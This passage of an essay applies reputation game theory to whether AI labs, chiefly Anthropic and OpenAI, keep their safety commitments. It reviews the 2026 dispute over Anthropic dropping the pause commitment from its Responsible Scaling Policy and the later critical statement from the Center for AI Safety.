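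Stripped down, an opportunist keeps a promise as long as

*G* < *βV*,

where *G* is what it would gain now by dropping the promise, *V* is what its good name will be worth later, and *β*, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. Kreps and Wilson find that a very low *β* destroys the effect. If each town without a competitor is worth three times what a price war costs, a chain that gives the next town less than a quarter of the weight of the present one gives in at the first challenge.

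Both papers hold the stakes constant across rounds. When stakes rise, the inequality suggests that an opportunist will behave well on small matters and defect once *G* is large enough, even if many rounds remain. This prediction extends the papers' results. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) is closer to this case because it models people who earn trust through reliable service and identifies when they benefit from exploiting it.

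A lab's largest decision could combine a very large *G* with a very small *V*. If its leaders believe they are about to build a system powerful enough to end the competition, they have the most to gain from going ahead and may not expect to need anyone's trust afterwards. Years of punctual safety reports would be poor evidence of what they would do in that situation. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence because it put much more of the business at risk, but it was still a smaller decision than whether to stop building AI when a rival is about to overtake the lab.

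In these models, a single lapse destroys the chain's reputation for good, and Kreps and Wilson admit they made reputation this fragile in order to make it powerful. This is an important mismatch with the labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped famous commitments and can still recruit staff and raise money. Their leaders also don't know which decision will be the last, and some presumably care about avoiding a catastrophe for its own sake, which would lower *G*.

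Kreps and Wilson also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by starting from the right small doubt, and game theory offers no help in choosing that doubt. The models can show how an opportunistic lab would behave, but not how many labs are opportunistic.

### Lapses that nobody can quite see

Anyone can see whether a chain store fought a price war, but outsiders see much less of what happens inside a lab, and this difference changes the result.

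*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived player whose actions the public can't observe directly. The public sees only a signal, which is more often good when the player behaves well. The player is either committed to behaving well or an ordinary type that does whatever pays. The ordinary type can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would have no reason to choose if the public knew its type. In the long run, the public almost certainly learns which type it is.

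Cripps and colleagues (2003) explain why in a working version of the paper. Once people feel sure about the player, one bad signal hardly changes their minds. The ordinary type therefore keeps making small lapses, since each does almost no harm to its reputation, but together they reveal its type.

A made-up example shows how slowly a track record can change an estimate. Suppose a lab's quarterly safety results look good 90% of the time if it takes care and 70% of the time if it cuts corners. Someone who is 99% sure that the lab takes care sees a bad result. Bad results are three times as likely if the lab cuts corners, so their confidence drops only to 97%. If the lab is cutting corners, about nine in every thirty results will be bad, and this person will need roughly thirty results, or more than seven years, to think the two explanations equally likely.

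Under the theorem, outsiders eventually learn the truth, but that is not much use if the lab makes its largest decision first. The theorem also suggests looking for lapses that are easy to excuse. An opportunist would avoid dramatic breaches, because everybody can see them. Refused requests for computing power, thinner testing and vaguer wording would do less harm to its reputation, since each has an innocent explanation. Better monitoring helps directly, because a lapse does more harm to a lab's reputation when outsiders can see it for certain.

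The weakest assumption in Cripps and colleagues' model is that the player's type never changes. They think a realistic model of long-run reputation needs something that keeps renewing the public's uncertainty. They also assume that, given enough signals, the public can tell good behaviour from bad. Labs choose many of the signals they publish, so even a patient observer might never learn the truth.

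### Trust after a betrayal

Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, models a government whose type can change. A trustworthy government always taxes at a moderate rate, while an opportunistic one can either do the same or confiscate everything people have produced. In every period there is a small chance that one type replaces the other, and the public can't see it happen. People produce only if they think confiscation is unlikely enough.

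After a confiscation, everyone knows that the government was opportunistic. Good behaviour can still slowly rebuild trust, because a trustworthy government may have replaced it since. An opportunistic government can't always behave well, because people would then trust it immediately after a betrayal and it would lose nothing by betraying them. It can't always confiscate either, because a single period of restraint would then be enough to earn it an excellent reputation. So it confiscates unpredictably, with a rising probability, until people trust it fully, and then it confiscates for certain.

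The table below applies Phelan's formulas to illustrative numbers. Each period, the government has a 5% chance of changing type, in either direction, and people will risk producing if the chance of confiscation is 40% or less.

| Periods of good behaviour since the last betrayal | Chance that the government is trustworthy | Chance of betrayal if it is opportunistic | Overall chance of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
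| 0 | 5% | 42% | 40% |
| 1 | 13% | 46% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | 41% | 67% | 40% |
| 4 | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 5% |

A recent betrayal is a warning, because the risk stays at 40% for several periods before falling sharply. But the risk from an opportunist that has not yet betrayed anyone is highest when everyone trusts it, because it can take the most then. The overall risk falls only because few opportunists wait that long.

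The model suggests that a lab that has dropped a major commitment should regain some trust, but not much, after a year or two of good conduct. If the lab then faces its largest decision, its recent good conduct is more reassuring if it was also tempted to misbehave during that time. Phelan also conjectures that trust would fall before any betrayal if people could see that a government was about to need money badly. *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025) models a related case in which governments switch between responsible and irresponsible regimes during crises, when their needs are large. Similarly, a lab's promises would deserve less trust when it is short of cash or falling behind, whatever its record.

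Several of Phelan's assumptions don't fit the labs. His trustworthy government has no choice to make, so it never departs from a promise, even under pressure or for a good reason. A lab's change of leadership is usually public, so outsiders can reconsider its record right away instead of having to infer the change from later behaviour. And in his model enough good behaviour always restores trust, whereas in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment it did not do so after deception.

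### When one lab pays for another's record

In all these models, the public judges a single player by its own past actions. People who can't follow each lab closely may judge all the labs together, which weakens each lab's reason to behave well.

Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, shows that new members of an organisation can suffer for the "original sin" of their elders long after the elders have left. Tirole's 1993 working paper sets out the mechanism, using corruption as the example. Employers have a chance *x* of discovering that a worker has cheated before. If they discover nothing, they fall back on what they know about workers in general. In the simplest case, an opportunistic worker whom employers would otherwise trust stays honest as long as

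*G* < *xδ*(*B* − *b*),

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *δ* is the weight on the future, and *B* − *b* is how much more a trusted worker earns than a distrusted one. If trust is worth 10 and *δ* is 0.9, a 50% chance of discovery deters any cheating that gains less than 4.5. At a 10% chance, the limit is 0.9.

Now suppose cheating is unusually profitable for one period, and everyone cheats. Those workers have spoiled their records, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have clean records, but employers can't tell them from older workers whose cheating went undiscovered, and so distrust them too. If the distrust will last long enough, newcomers gain nothing by staying honest. They cheat as well, and employers distrust the next generation for the same reason. In the 1993 version, a one-period crackdown doesn't end the cycle, although the published paper gives conditions under which a group can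 rebuild its reputation.

If labs resemble these workers, a run of departures across the industry would make the next one more likely, even at a lab that had kept its commitments. When that lab faced its largest decision, it would expect regulators and the public to distrust it whatever it did, so it would have less to lose by departing from its commitments too. Making individual labs' records easier to check would help, because it raises *x* and lets a careful lab earn trust separately from the rest of the industry.

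But the leading labs are few and famous, so outsiders can tell them apart far better than the employers in Tirole's model can tell workers apart. Anthropic gained many users when it alone refused the Pentagon's terms, which would not have happened if the public had treated all labs as one group.

The theory probably fits better inside a lab. Tirole also considers companies whose customers see the average quality of the products but not who made each one. A worker there has a reason to protect the company's reputation only if the company notices and punishes poor work. Outsiders similarly judge OpenAI as a whole, and rarely know which manager turned down a safety team's request for chips. That manager bears little of the damage to OpenAI's reputation unless senior leaders care enough to find out.

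## The dispute over what outsiders should infer

When Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026, its critics and some of its staff argued publicly about how much to trust its next promise. Almost nobody wanted the company to pause just because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thought Anthropic should never have published it, and that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

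### The case for strong distrust

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collected the main arguments for distrust. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's staff assured people that the company would behave in certain ways later.
2. People relied on those assurances when they decided whether to join the company, support it or stop criticising it.
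3. Anthropic dropped the assurances when keeping them looked costly.
4. It has done this more than once under the same leaders.
5. Outsiders should therefore expect its next assurance to fail too, once keeping it becomes costly.

Some Anthropic staff accept much of this. Drake Thomas, who works there, wrote that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement, including his own. He also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who worried about safety.

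There is more dispute over how much the burden of keeping the old policy motivated the rewrite. Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws. But one flaw he describes is that the old policy might have required a pause lasting years, so avoiding that burden was part of the reason even in his account.

The argument is persuasive mainly because the pattern repeated. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When Habryka later complained that Anthropic had broken that promise, employees told him that it had only ever been vague, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. If Habryka's recollection is right, staff used the explicit commitment to restore trust lost over the vague one, and the company then dropped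 the RSP commitment too.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes a broader claim. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to do an expensive safe thing go back on it "every single time" they have to follow through. He allowed one exception, when Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind to get an ethics board. The claim is too strong, because Anthropic put its promised safeguards against biological weapons in place in 2025, at some expense, and a few months after Yudkowsky wrote, OpenAI delayed Astra. He could answer that neither expense was large enough to count, but by that standard very few promises have been tested, and "every single time" covers only a handful of cases.

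Mowshowitz's narrower conclusion fits the record better. He credits Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, and has more hope that a lab will take a stand today than that it will keep a promise to take one later.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's present harms, distrusts Anthropic for another reason. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the company always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current chatbots, and is now dropping a "veneer of safety". Someone who agrees with her had little reason to trust the original policy, so its removal shouldn't change their view much.

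### Samin's question

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, made the case for distrust to Anthropic's employees. He listed the company's apparent reversals, including those on the frontier, Gulf investment, exit agreements and regulation. He then asked how likely employees would be to see these reversals if the company's leaders cared more about winning the race than about safety and had to mislead their staff about it, and how likely if Anthropic were truthful about what it was.

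This is a likelihood ratio in plain words, and it is a better question than whether each reversal has an explanation, because a company can have a plausible explanation for every one of them and still be untrustworthy. But the answer depends on which events go on the list. One commenter complained that Samin had written to lower trust in Anthropic and not to find out what was going on there. In this commenter's view, a fair assessment would compare Anthropic with a stated standard, such as how other labs or companies in general behave, and would ask how often honest leaders have to change their minds. (The commenter disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.)

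The question also omits some possible answers. Another commenter thought coordinated deception was extremely unlikely, because so many of Anthropic's staff had already quit OpenAI over that kind of behaviour. The commenter found it more plausible that the leaders mean well but hold biased beliefs, describe events in self-serving ways and sometimes lose track of things, as people in large organisations do. Samin replied that this was closer to his own view than coordinated deception was.

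The difference between dishonest leaders and well-meaning ones who can talk themselves into things is important for judging their honesty. It matters much less to someone deciding whether to rely on a promise, because the well-meaning leaders may drop it about as readily as the dishonest ones.

### Hubinger's words and Habryka's market

Much of the argument was about an old exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence committing the company to pause, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

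After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Habryka cited this exchange as proof that staff had presented it as binding. Hubinger disputed that reading. He said he had been explaining the policy's limits, which were plainly stated, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka compared this to a website owner who assures a worried user that the privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. Thomas agreed with Habryka that staff had given such assurances but thought this exchange was a bad example.

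Hubinger's reading of his own words is defensible, since the complaint was about clarity. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, and someone told that it was lazy to doubt the company would do so would hardly have expected it to delete the conditions for pausing.

Hubinger's own forecast makes him look more sincere. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a market on the question on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts, and later pointed out that its terms made no exception for Anthropic changing the policy. Hubinger seems more likely to have believed in the commitments than to have privately thought they were easy to rewrite, since the prediction would have been odd if he had. This doesn't make employees' assurances more reliable, because a senior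 researcher could be honest and still misjudge what his company would do.

By April 2026 the market stood at about 0%. This is weak evidence that the bettors forecast well, because Anthropic had already removed the rule that might have forced a pause. Prices from 2024 or 2025 would be better evidence of whether outsiders saw the change coming. The market was also limited to pauses that the policy required, so the halt in releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November may not count, because version 3.4 did not clearly require it.

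That halt is a better test of another prediction. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if the company paused for a long time and lost something important by doing so. Few people on either side have said so clearly what would change their minds. Whether the November halt qualifies depends on how long it lasts and how much revenue Anthropic gives up.

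### The case for judging revisions on their merits

Karnofsky's argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* can also be set out in steps:

1. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and he expected the first version to change a great deal.
2. Nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good rules for the AI of 2026.
3. Following a bad rule can make people less safe, for instance by taking staff away from more useful work.
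4. The fact that a company loosened a rule is therefore neither good nor bad, and people should ask whether the new policy is better.

He adds that an overly strict rule can lead staff to follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and can turn people in the company against safety work in general. He wants revisions to face serious scrutiny, but he objects to starting from a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is wrong.

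The LessWrong user aysja replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. To aysja, that promise was the main reason to value the policy. Karnofsky answered that other large projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to limit later changes to the details.

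Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, defended the rewrite as a response to changed conditions, saying the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, objected to that kind of defence on the grounds that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. He seems right about what the promise was for. His argument means that bad conditions can't fully excuse dropping the promise, though it doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept a promise that had become harmful.

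Judging on the merits also requires information that Anthropic has and outsiders mostly lack, such as how its models perform, how good its security is and what it would lose by pausing. One commenter was surprised at how little anyone had said about the leaders' financial interests. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.) Those interests are a reason to want independent checks on the facts behind Karnofsky's arguments, but not to dismiss the arguments, which readers can assess for themselves. The outside review of Anthropic's August risk report was one such check, and more of them would make Karnofsky's request more reasonable.

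### "It was never a commitment"

Anthropic's defenders have twice answered the charge of a broken promise, first about the frontier and then about the pause, by saying that no such promise was made. This helps against the charge of dishonesty, because if "we commit to pause" meant "our current policy is to pause, and we may change it", nobody lied or broke a commitment.

But the same meaning must then also apply to Anthropic's later statements. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said after the rewrite that if all competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, "we are committed to doing as well or better". When Thomas said that version 3.0 committed Anthropic to reporting on risks from some unreleased models, Habryka objected to the word "committed" and suggested "intending". Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz still preferred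 "intending".

Thomas's version is the most useful because it makes a testable claim. He says that Anthropic follows its published policies while they are in force, that people should criticise it loudly when it doesn't, and that nobody should treat the policies as permanent promises. The record mostly supports him. The clearest breaches are the four small lapses that Anthropic itself reported in 2024.

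Anthropic's pause commitment lasted only 29 months. A promise of this kind is somewhat useful for predicting what the company will do over a few months, but much less useful for a decision that depends on what it will do in several years, such as choosing a career. People say they relied on the pause commitment for these longer-term decisions.

The defence therefore supports the company's honesty but gives outsiders less reason to rely on its next promise. Anthropic could avoid this trade-off by stating how long a commitment will last, what would justify changing it and who outside the company would have to agree. As Mowshowitz points out, a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so at the start. The old escape clause did mention rivals, but only as a conditional exception, and few readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic would hold back only if everyone else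 did.

### Whether OpenAI's history is evidence about Anthropic

The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote after the rewrite that AI companies "are more alike than different" and that they will always disappoint people who trust them to regulate themselves. Some critics want to stop calling them labs and treat them as ordinary profit-maximising companies. On this view, OpenAI's departures were a warning about Anthropic from the start, because both companies need capital, sell to the same customers and fear falling behind.

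Anthropic's founders could answer that they left OpenAI because they disagreed with how it was run, so they are especially unlikely to repeat its conduct. Anthropic's response to the Pentagon's ultimatum supports this argument, since it refused terms that OpenAI accepted.

Their departure doesn't completely separate the two histories, though. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that in 2019 Amodei argued for scaling up its language models as fast as possible while holding back their release. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, although some colleagues favoured a more gradual approach. His position resembles Anthropic's later reasoning that a careful lab needs to be at the front, which suggests that his willingness to build leading models predates any commercial pressure at Anthropic.

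OpenAI's conduct since he left shows how competition and investors can change a lab, and so raises the estimated chance that any lab will drop a burdensome promise. It can't show that Anthropic's leaders are dishonest or help anyone choose between the two companies.

### Candid and quiet revisions

Mowshowitz, one of the harsher critics of the rewrite, thanked Anthropic for announcing it. He considers it more honest to drop a commitment openly than to break it silently later or change it just before releasing a model. Karnofsky agrees about the timing, and thinks a last-minute change would have encouraged other labs to abandon their own safeguards. He wishes the revision had come much sooner.

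Openness about dropping a promise is useful whatever anyone's motives, because people who know the promise is gone can change jobs, press for a law or stop relying on it. People who relied on OpenAI's ban on military use had no notice of its deletion until a journalist spotted it.

However, Anthropic was less open about the rewrite than it first appears. Thomas recalled that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely visible to staff by January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. In the meantime, Anthropic published two smaller revisions that kept the pause commitment. A company can't announce every idea its staff discuss, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only shortly before they were published. Still, Anthropic could have said that it was reconsidering the pause, which people making long-term plans would have wanted to know.

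*Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic has been evasive about its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has many supporters in AI safety. It argues that being evasive about links anyone can verify makes it harder to trust the company to be honest when the stakes are higher. The reasoning has some merit, because Anthropic could easily have been straightforward. But companies often distance themselves from unpopular associations, so this kind of evasiveness does little to distinguish an untrustworthy lab from an ordinary one.

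When a lab is open about revising a commitment, outsiders have more reason to believe what it says about its present plans, but only weak evidence that it will carry them out once they become expensive.

### Punishing the lab that promised more

Karnofsky worries that if people treat every loosening of a commitment as dishonourable, companies will be afraid to try things, admit mistakes or fix rules that don't work. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to react so angrily. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than OpenAI for hardly taking safety seriously.

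Mowshowitz replies that the anger was the enforcement mechanism. No court would have made Anthropic pause, so fear of the reaction was one of the few things that could make the company keep its word. If critics had not objected, there would have been even less pressure to keep the next promise.

Both effects are real, and which one matters more depends on what people punish. If they punish a company for admitting a change, others will learn to hide theirs, as many companies apparently did with their emissions targets. If they punish only broken promises, the safest course for a company is to promise nothing. Critics could reduce both problems by reacting more strongly to silent changes than to announced ones, and by also criticising labs that never made a comparable promise.

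A less ambitious first policy might not have been a loss, either. Karnofsky already doubted in 2023 that a company could protect its models against state-backed thieves if powerful AI arrived soon. A policy that included this doubt would have attracted less praise, but people would have known what they were relying on. But the ambitious version helped persuade other companies to write their own frameworks, which a modest one might not have done.

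### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center says Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

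The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that people who want to build AI as fast as possible signed alongside people who want to slow it down. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see a danger in companies that persuade themselves that their dominance will benefit everyone.

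The range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who feel betrayed over the RSP. But they may not agree on what the company will do next, since an accelerationist and a safety researcher could sign for nearly opposite reasons.

The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic announced that it was giving up the pause, but Zhu found many smaller changes in the same rewrite that the company had not identified. The charge about lobbying also has some basis, since Anthropic opposed part of California's SB 1047 before lawmakers amended it.

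Hubinger had already answered a similar accusation in September, when a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Coxon on OpenAI and Anthropic: "Neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI. Someone who accepts all of this could believe, without contradiction, that Anthropic's staff are sincere and that the company is not safe.

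The statement is also compatible with Anthropic being safer than its rivals. One signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose summer index ranked Anthropic first. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic halted general releases of new advanced models. The halt is some evidence against the view that Anthropic never slows down, but the statement's main complaint was about what Anthropic is building rather than what it releases.

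### What each side would have people do

Samin's most useful suggestion for staff is to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, which will make it harder to explain away each new departure from the lab's commitments. He also asks those who make the models more capable to consider stopping that work, or to press for stronger governance. Coxon chose to leave. Karnofsky's argument favours staying, because he thinks these policies work mainly through employees who take them seriously, so a lab that lost such people would have a weaker policy whatever the text said. Thomas asked outsiders to read version 3.0 and criticise its details, because he expected too little discussion of whether the new policy would have good consequences.

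Investors have heard less specific advice. The statement urges everyone to reject what it calls Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the share sale the next day raised more than $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that Anthropic had earlier used the RSP to attract investors who cared about safety. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, but pointed out that the company's first big round came well before the policy. Because the founders control most shareholder votes, prospective investors who distrust the company can do little except decline to buy. Those who do invest for safety reasons could follow Karnofsky's suggestion and compare the quality of different companies' risk reports, which is more informative than comparing the wording of their policies.

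The two sides come closest to agreeing on what lawmakers should do. Habryka thinks the rewrite shows that promises to slow down once a model reaches some threshold have failed. He wants lawmakers to impose measures that take effect immediately, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI or limits on building data centres. Karnofsky expects governments to find it easier to require what companies already do, so he wants companies to adopt more safety practices that the law can later make compulsory. But he agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies".

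Amodei went further in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and giving the government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use regulation for its own benefit, much as the November statement alleges.

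A company risks little by endorsing strict laws that are unlikely to pass. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on the long history of technology companies that say one thing publicly and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. The test of Amodei's proposals will therefore be whether Anthropic supports a bill that contains them, including the parts that would slow Anthropic down. If such a bill passed, a regulator could enforce the rules whether or not anyone trusted the company, and Anthropic could no longer remove them by revising its policy.
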